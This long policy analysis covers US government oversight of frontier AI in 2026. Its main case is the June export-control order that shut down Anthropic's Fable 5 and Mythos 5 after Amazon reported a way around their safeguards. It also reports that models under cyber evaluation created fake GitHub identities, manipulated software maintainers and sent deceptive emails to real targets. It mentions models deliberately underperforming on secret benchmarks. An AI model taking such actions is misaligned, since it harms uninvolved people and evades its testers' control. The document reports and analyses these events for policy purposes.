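On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning research group, asked the President to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and who has access to it. As of early December, no public version appears to exist, and the NSA does not seem to have announced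 that any model is a covered frontier model. Because the benchmark is classified, the NSA could have designated several without telling the public.

The best-known release delays since July, those of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1, were OpenAI's own decisions, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, and Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. The government may have played a part in either delay, but there is no public evidence of a request like the one it made over GPT-5.6.

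On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed another voluntary arrangement, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and create a board committee to study the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and described it as self-policing (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text leaves open the possibility that these steps will later become law. The administration has not explained how it will check that companies carry them out, and auditors chosen by the companies are a poor substitute for tests by people with access to classified information.

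In October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). If it becomes involved in reviewing models, developers will have to satisfy one more body.

### Open-weight and foreign models

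The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, but Nolan's sources believe the framework leaves open-weight models out. Developers of such models disagree about whether this helps them. Avoiding a review that could delay a launch may let them catch up with the leaders, but customers may prefer a closed model that seems to have government approval. Some companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could choose to submit a model.

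Excluding open-weight models is hard to defend on security grounds, because a developer cannot recall published weights. The best argument for excluding them is competition with China. If Chinese developers have already published an equally capable model, delaying an American open model protects nobody and loses its developer customers. The argument fails for an American model that is well ahead of the Chinese ones, so a sensible framework would at least cover such models.

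Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are very unlikely to hand an unreleased model to the NSA, so CAISI examines their models after release. It has evaluated DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai published on 16 June 2026. Besides measuring abilities, CAISI is supposed to look for security weaknesses, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in such models. If CAISI publishes its results, they can help an American bank decide whether to install a Chinese model, but testing after release cannot keep the weights away from attackers.

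### Cyber tests and the British comparison

The order focuses on advanced hacking, which was an obvious place to start because Anthropic's Mythos Preview had alarmed officials in April. A model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon would not become a covered frontier model unless it was also good enough at cyberattacks. CAISI tests for biological and chemical dangers, so officials might still learn of the problem, but they would have to deal with it outside the order's process.

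Testers can measure a model's cyber abilities fairly directly by giving it a protected system and seeing whether it breaks in. For biological weapons, they have to rely on harmless stand-ins and expert judgement. Starting with a narrow benchmark for the danger that is easiest to measure makes sense, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof that the model is safe in general.

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests American models and has been more open about what it finds. In July 2026 it recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Nolan, the models had created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software, and sent deceptive emails. The institute traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours,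 but its researchers did not fully understand why the models had moved from the test environment to real targets.

The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards. This helps testers find out what a model can do, but here it also exposed outsiders to the models. The institute is now building network controls and real-time monitoring to catch such behaviour earlier. CAISI also often receives models with weakened safeguards, so it runs a similar risk, and it has far less money for containment. The public might not hear about a CAISI test that went wrong.

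*AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October the British institute published technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models. Developers anywhere can use published guidance to improve their tests, which they can't do with a classified benchmark. But the institute depends on American companies for access to their leading models, and Conner notes that nobody outside the process knows whether the American framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, American officials would be cutting off the British institute, which is the better-funded tester.

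### Whether the system is voluntary

The administration defends the order by pointing to its disclaimer and to the companies' agreement, and presents it as a way to work with industry without burdensome regulation. David Sacks, who co-leads the President's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for the extra scrutiny. In O'Brien's report, Sacks recalls that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". After such a warning, any government would probably want to see the next model early.

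Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the system is voluntary in name only. He acknowledges that no single step amounts to licensing, but says the steps do together, because the administration sets the standards, influences who gets early access and decides when the public can have a model. He says developers comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic.

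The GPT-5.6 case supports much of this. OpenAI wanted to launch on 26 June, waited because the government asked, and launched the day after the reported clearance. The evidence that it acted out of fear is circumstantial, since OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to stay on good terms with the government. But it could hardly ignore the risk of receiving an is-informed letter, since the Commerce Department had just sent one to a direct competitor. The order does seem to make testing voluntary, but leading developers of closed models seem to have less choice than that word suggests. An intervention rule has started to work like a permission-first rule, without the published criteria or deadlines that normally come with a licence.

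Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries more about abuse. Without public rules, an administration could give one political party early access to a powerful model and refuse the other, or delay a company's product while approving one from a competitor in which the President's family had invested. Conner's examples are hypothetical, but they show why the selection of trusted partners needs outside scrutiny, even if every choice so far has been sound.

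The administration has not clearly explained in public why it is keeping the whole framework secret. Forlini could not establish whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid outside criticism or something else. There is a good case for keeping the benchmark itself secret, because a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do badly on them, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which abilities the NSA fears most. But publishing the procedure, including who decides, how long a review can take and how a developer can contest the result, would not help an attacker. The 28 organisations made a similar distinction, accepting that some portions might have to stay confidential.

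Smaller developers have a more practical complaint. A source told Nolan that officials presented the framework to only a handful of companies. Those companies can design their tests and launch schedules around it, while a start-up has to guess whether its next model will qualify. The coalition letter warns that this could strengthen the largest developers and let them shape the rules in their own favour. A 30-day wait might also be much harder on a small company with only one product. But few small companies are likely to build a model that reaches a high cyber threshold, so most may lose more from the uncertainty than from the reviews.

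Critics disagree about the remedy. Conner wants Congress to give the President a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants to give oversight to a civilian agency, where outsiders can question it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, fears that the secret system will be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions. Publishing the procedure would partly address all of these concerns and would not require a new law.

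Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, looks to the courts instead. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, quotes a post in which Ball calls the First Amendment the source of the most important legal questions in AI and asks which cases would best show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. Ball expects national security to make such cases difficult, and some AI safety advocates worry that a victory could endanger the milder regulation he supports. When a company agrees to a request, as OpenAI did, there may also be no order for a judge to review, and the company has little reason to sue a government whose approval it will need for its next model. Ball therefore asks who outside the AI companies would have standing to bring a case.

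## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models down for all customers that night. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the US government had never before used export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market. The order lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was legal.

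| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners |
| 11 June | Amazon warns officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes the licence requirement, and Anthropic shuts down both models |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
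| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the licence requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to general use |

### The launch and Amazon's warning

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer, and the company gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Anthropic's models to find and repair software flaws.

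Officials were already worried about some of those partners. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the programme began in April with 12 American companies and then added about 40 more. Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and officials approved it. The Washington Post reported that the company then added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

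Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 after its release, found a way around its safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. This account comes from two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials on the evening of 11 June or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

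An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

### What the letter required

Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered exports, re-exports, transfers within a foreign country, and deemed exports to foreign people in the United States. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* adds that Anthropic had to apply through BIS's usual online portal, and that the requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it in another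 letter. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

The order was an is-informed letter. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular buyers in China, and often follows them with a public rule. Nvidia received one in 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. A chipmaker that receives a typical letter loses some Chinese customers but can still sell to everyone else. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented.

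Anthropic could have applied for licences, but a BIS licence normally lists the permitted users, and Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Licences might have restored access for some large foreign customers, but they could not have reopened a public service.

### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic already kept its most advanced models from foreign adversaries. The order was much harder to comply with because it depended on a user's nationality as well as location. If a French engineer and an American colleague both used Fable 5 from the same office in Chicago, only the American could lawfully continue, and Anthropic could not tell from their requests which was which. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately.

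Many people also use a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that businesses build models into internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents, which send requests without anyone logging in to Anthropic's service. Anthropic may know which company is paying but not who typed the question. Checking account holders' passports would therefore have missed many users. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy so it could collect citizenship information, according to HSF Kramer, presumably to prepare for such checks.

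The shutdown also affected people working to make the models safer. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating them, and the order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using them.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to stop everyone from using Fable 5, and chose export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. Some of the reporting supports this. The 1 p.m. demand was to take the models down, and it did not mention screening foreigners. Axios's *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) also cites an unnamed official who said the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. If Transformer is right, the government used a rule about foreigners to get a domestic shutdown it had no obvious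 power to order directly. Ten days earlier, in Executive Order 14409, the President had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models.

### Emerging technology: section 4817(b)(1)

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The Act's examples of such controls include informing a person that it needs a licence, so Congress expected the department to impose them by letter.

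An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). BIS had cited the same part of the Act when it listed quantum computers in 2024, so the expert probably meant the power to impose an interim control by letter. The quantum controls were public and had technical thresholds, whereas Lutnick's letter only named two products.

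The department probably did not follow the required procedure. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether it had completed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The department could hardly have given the public notice and time to comment on two models that had been available for three days. It might argue that an earlier process had already identified AI in general, since its 2018 notice listed AI among the emerging technologies to consider. That would be a very broad reading, because the notice only asked industry what to control.

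Lawyers also disagree about whether an AI model is "technology". The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, such as the drawings a factory needs to make a qubit chip. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. The government could answer that a model's weights are information needed to run it, which is roughly how the withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule treated them. But that argument supports controlling the weights, and Fable 5's customers never received those.

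### Military intelligence: section 744.22(b)

The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia, will use an item or obtain it through someone else. Lutnick wrote that officials saw this risk in the two models.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern a factual basis, but it found no precedent for using a country-specific rule to restrict every foreign person in the world. The letter gave no evidence, for example, that a hospital in Canada was likely to become a front for a Chinese intelligence service.

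A reasonable argument for covering friendly countries is that a hostile intelligence service could set up a company in Singapore or steal a German customer's password, and Anthropic might not notice. But the same service could use a front company in Delaware or an American's password, and the order did not formally restrict American users. The argument would also apply to any other model with similar abilities.

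The risk of diversion applies more to the dispute over Mythos 5's partners than to Amazon's finding about Fable 5. If a company with Chinese ties had access to a model with few safeguards, officials had good reason to ask who else might use it. They could have addressed much of that concern by restricting the partner list, as they eventually did.

### Remote access and the old BIS opinions

A customer in Paris who uses a model running in Virginia receives only its answers. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no controlled technology or source code. The opinions were still on the BIS website at the end of June 2026, according to Mayer Brown, and companies across the industry had relied on them.

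Lutnick's order treated access to the model as a transfer of the model. According to HEAL Security, the letter cites regulations that define an export as sending or taking an item out of the country, which describes shipping the weights much better than answering a question. Anthropic could perhaps have argued that its remote service fell outside the order. But it would have been reckless to rely on that argument and keep the service running, because the company risked criminal penalties and the government had just demanded a shutdown.

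Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) similarly describes export law being extended from transfers of technology to the mere use of a model. If remote use can be an export, companies that sell cloud software for finding security flaws might also need licences for foreign customers, and for foreign employees in the United States.

Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 Act to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown takes it as a sign that BIS does not yet have this power. The bill alone is weak evidence, because legislators sometimes write a power into law to settle whether it already exists. The three opinions are stronger evidence, because they record what BIS itself thought the law meant. An agency can change its mind,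 but BIS does not seem to have explained publicly why it did so here. Its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips avoids the problem by restricting shipments of the chips to foreign data centres, since those shipments are ordinary exports.

The government's security argument was still sensible, because an attacker who wants working attack code needs only the model's answer. A rule that protects only the weights would miss much of the danger. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* makes the related point that models used remotely go beyond what traditional export controls assume. Even if officials were right that remote use can be dangerous, they may have lacked the legal power to license it.

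Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". One of his objections was based on the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. This argument looks weaker than the one about remote access, since Anthropic was selling access to a service and had not published the code or weights.

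### How serious the flaw was

Anthropic had warned that its Mythos models were too dangerous for general release. It then released Fable 5, which relies on safeguards to keep the same abilities from the public, so officials had reason to take any report of a bypass seriously. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who had little sympathy for the company and wrote that a government will eventually believe you "if you describe your product as a munition".

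An administration official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

Anthropic disputed this on the night of the shutdown. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. It described the flaws the model had found as minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models and reported that several weaker ones could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic named could do the same,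 including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

Anthropic also gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Few of them can have seen the evidence, so the letter mainly shows that defenders valued the model and feared the precedent.

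The public evidence favours Anthropic's view that the flaw was minor, but most of it comes from Anthropic. The company ran the comparison tests and chose to show Moussouris the report. Other models could solve the same examples, but that doesn't prove the technique would fail on harder ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos's unusual abilities. The government could have answered by publishing even a short summary of its own tests.

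### Whether Anthropic refused to act

The two sides also disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. Most witnesses are anonymous, and nearly all have a stake in the story.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The government tested Fable 5 before launch and approved its release | An unnamed person close to Anthropic |
| Officials spent hours early on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model | An unnamed official |
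| The initial call gave Anthropic 90 minutes and no details | An unnamed source close to Anthropic |
| Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | David Sacks, a White House adviser, by name |
| Anthropic never refused to fix a problem | An unnamed source close to Anthropic |
| Anthropic showed a "lack of seriousness" about the release | An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking |

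Sacks made the accusation in a post on X, which Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) summarises. He said the administration had issued the order reluctantly and hoped Fable 5 would soon return. Fox Business reports that officials had also told Anthropic this release would be the first test case for the June executive order.

The accounts agree that Anthropic kept the models running until the letter arrived. The company may have been willing to fix the flaw but refused to take the models offline during the repair, which would make both Sacks and the company's source partly right. A voluntary pause of a day or two would have been a reasonable precaution if officials had shown Anthropic their evidence. If they really gave the company 90 minutes and no details, it had very little basis for a decision that affected hundreds of millions of users.

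Kahn reports that some critics saw the June order as further punishment of Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the company had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, who had worked in the Trump White House, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about security, and called it "cartoonish" either way. The bad relationship probably made compromise harder. But revenge alone is a poor explanation, because the warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors and the NSA reportedly had its own concerns beforehand.

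Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the government's fullest public account at a House hearing in July. Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had raised the matter, and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global reported that when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the government's testing centre. Any evaluation of Amazon's finding must have been quick, because Lutnick sent the letter the day after Jassy's call.

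### The partial exemption and the lifting

Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, let more than 100 US companies and government agencies use Mythos 5 without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes Lutnick as finding "appropriate safeguards" for those partners. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so access for these users now depended on their employer rather than their nationality.

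Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because officials could vet a hundred institutions but not the general public. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". The exemption worked like a licence that named its permitted users, except that the government could change it by letter.

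On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement that BIS had evaluated the risks "now presented" by them. The third letter, which Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes, listed three commitments by Anthropic:

- to look for security risks and deal with them;
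- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

Lutnick can reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks these commitments. Spencer Fane criticises the letter for setting no criteria for doing so and offering no hearing or appeal. The firm's lawyers represented Legion LegalTech against the government, so they are not neutral, but the sentence they quote from the letter does leave the decision almost entirely to the department.

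Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 returned at first only for the approved American organisations, even though it no longer needed a licence. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to restore access for other partners. The government therefore still influenced who could use Mythos 5 after the order had formally ended.

### Testing the repair

Anthropic's main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. By the company's figures, in more than 99 percent of cases it stops the technique Amazon reported. It also increases the number of harmless programming requests that get blocked. When it blocks a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

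According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the only publicly known independent test of the repair, and the only source for it is Anthropic, which needed to pass. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* mentions reports that officials had told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations, which may explain why CAISI's own account is missing.

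CAISI reportedly judged both the old and new safeguards to be extraordinarily strong, which makes it hard to explain why the government considered the risk unacceptable on 12 June. CAISI may have reached that view only after the shutdown, when it had time for proper tests. If so, a few more days of testing before the order might have changed the decision.

The conditions for lifting the order also seem to have changed. On the first day, an official said the model must stay locked until the government had strengthened its own systems. The following week, the press reported that officials were demanding safeguards nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts think no developer can currently provide. In the end, Lutnick accepted a better classifier and promises of cooperation. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* quotes Christopher Padilla,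 who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, on "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Other developers could learn from the case that they should negotiate, but not what a fix must achieve for an order to be lifted.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have since begun to draft a common scale for how severe such bypasses are. It would rate each bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how hard the method is to find. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. Companies that sell AI models have an interest in a lenient scale, so government testers should help set it.

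### Compared with a licence application

| | Ordinary export licence | The June order |
|---|---|---|
| Who begins | The exporter applies | The Commerce Department sends a letter |
| What happens meanwhile | The export has not started and must wait | The service is already running and must stop |
| Time to a decision | 62 days on average in 2025 | About a day after Amazon's warning |
| Other departments | Defense, State and Energy can object and appeal | No formal approval needed |
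| The company's reply | 20 days to respond before a refusal becomes final | Private talks after the shutdown |

The order's main advantage was its speed. If Fable 5 had given the public a new way to attack banks or hospitals, waiting 39 days for other departments to make recommendations would have been unreasonable. The talks that followed were also faster than the licensing system. If Anthropic had applied for a licence on Monday 15 June, the other departments could have taken until 24 July to give their views, and a dispute among them could have lasted until 13 September before it reached the President.

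The order was issued without the formal vote, but other parts of the government were involved. Bessent took the call from Jassy, the NSA had pressed for controls, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, joined the talks on 15 June. The informal route lacked the usual duty to give legal reasons for recommending a refusal, which would have required someone to explain why a risk of Chinese espionage justified cutting off Canada.

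An emergency may justify acting before writing all this down, but the department could have given its reasons within days, while the models stayed offline. On 18 June the four House members were still asking what evidence the department had, when it had first raised its concerns, and who could decide to restore access.

### The Legion LegalTech suit

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and had built its product on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek a temporary block. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

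MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and accused the government of exceeding its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, among other laws. As a customer, Legion could describe a concrete loss, and unlike Anthropic, it did not have to negotiate future releases with the Commerce Department. But the order was addressed to Anthropic, so the government could have argued that Legion had no right to challenge it. Legion would also have had to overcome the Act's limits on lawsuits over export controls.

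The judge never had to decide the case because Legion dropped it after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) recounts. With the order gone, a court would probably have dismissed the case as moot, since there was nothing left to cancel. Anthropic never sued over the order. Cooperation worked faster than litigation in this case, and HSF Kramer suggests that it may for other companies in Anthropic's position.

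As a result, no court has decided whether using a model remotely is an export, whether the emerging-technology power covers a closed AI model, or whether a concern about China and Russia can justify a worldwide restriction. An order that lasts only a few weeks will usually end before a judge can rule on it, so these questions may still be unsettled when the next company receives such a letter. Kessler told the House committee in July that developers now knew BIS could restrict a model if they stayed out of the executive order's voluntary process, S&P Global reports.

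## Rules for ordering, limiting and lifting a stop

Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic specified which models and users it covered, but it gave no end date and no test that a repair had to pass. A complete stop procedure also sets out who may order the stop, what evidence they need, who can review it and what must happen before work resumes. Existing laws deal with most of these points, though usually for other products.

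### Who may start a stop, and on what evidence

The European Commission has one of the few explicit powers to take a general-purpose AI model off the market. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can ask a developer to meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A withdrawal stops the model from reaching new customers, and a recall also takes it back from existing ones or disables it. The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so there is almost no record of how Article 93 works in practice.

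The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can require a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. The Act doesn't repeat that condition for the harsher measures of restriction and recall, which only have to meet the vaguer test of being "necessary and appropriate". But EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall.

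In the United States, BIS can send an is-informed letter without an outside evaluation or a public account of its evidence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set a better example of acting early on incomplete evidence when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two crashes within five months had killed 346 people. Investigators had not yet established why the second aircraft crashed, but satellite data showed that the two flights had behaved similarly, which gave the FAA a specific finding that other experts could check.

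### Scope and time limits

A stop can cover one function, one group of users, a whole service or the training of the model behind it. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can restrict a model instead of recalling it, but only in the EU market. The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it does little about dangers that arise in the laboratory.

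The Act leaves member states responsible for national security, and it does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If France concluded that a model was helping foreign spies, it would have to act under French law. A model sold to both an army and the public remains under the Act, so the Commission could still restrict it as a danger to public health or safety. Europe has a fairly detailed procedure for stops on safety grounds, but the United States based its June order on national security, where its officials have the fewest procedural duties.

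Article 93 sets no maximum duration, and neither did Lutnick's letter. Patent secrecy orders and BIS's temporary 0Y521 entries expire after a year unless officials review and renew them, but a year is far too long for a commercial AI service. The American rule for temporary restraining orders is more suitable for emergencies. A judge can issue one without hearing the other side only if specific facts show immediate and irreparable harm. The order expires after at most 14 days, but the judge can extend it for the same period by stating the reasons on the record. Under that rule, an 18-day shutdown would have needed one extension.

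### Appeal and resumption

The Commission must normally give a developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts, unless the case is too urgent. It must state its grounds, and the developer can ask the EU's courts to cancel the decision and to suspend it in the meantime. The Commission can also negotiate first, and if the developer offers adequate commitments, it can make them binding by formal decision and close the case. Lutnick lifted the June order in return for commitments, but without a comparable procedure.

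The conditions for resuming were much clearer in the Boeing case, and an inspector could check each one. The FAA lifted the grounding after 20 months, on 18 November 2020, and issued a directive listing the changes each aircraft needed, including new flight-control software. Airlines also had to retrain their pilots.

AI regulators have no comparable checklist, but they could set conditions that a developer can meet, such as requiring safeguards to block the reported technique in 99 percent of CAISI's tests. A tester can confirm that result, whereas a requirement that nobody can bypass the safeguards is probably impossible to satisfy at present. *Escalation, Pause, and Moratorium Mechanisms*, an unsigned draft standard with no legal authority, covers AI and quantum systems and would generally keep a system paused if nobody can state the conditions for resuming. That default protects the public,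 but it could also let an official impose a permanent ban by leaving the conditions vague.

### Rasser's graduated remedies

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes an independent agency, created by Congress and built around CAISI. It would normally review frontier models for 30 days before release. If a credible and acute threat appeared, it would follow a faster procedure:

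1. The agency spends up to 72 hours checking the claim.
2. If the claim holds up, the agency issues a temporary order that fits the danger.
3. Independent evaluators check the finding, and the agency issues a written determination within 30 days.
4. The order lapses if the agency misses a deadline, and the developer can challenge the order in court.

The government would bear the burden of proof throughout. Rasser sets out four levels of response.

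| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow way around the safeguards | A patch and monitoring |
| A moderate increase in what people can do by misusing the model | Conditions on deployment, narrower access and more detailed logs |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and compulsory repairs |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, a classified review and escalation to other departments |

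In the dispute over Fable 5, these levels would have required officials to defend their choice of level with evidence and given them lawful options short of a shutdown. The levels alone would not have settled the dispute, since Anthropic would have put Amazon's finding on the first level and the government would have put it much higher.

Developers spend months testing their own models, but Rasser argues that 72 hours would be enough for the agency because it would check only one specific claim, using results it already had from the pre-release review. That seems feasible for a reported bypass, which a tester can try to reproduce. CAISI would need more people, since it has only about 30 staff. Rasser cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year.

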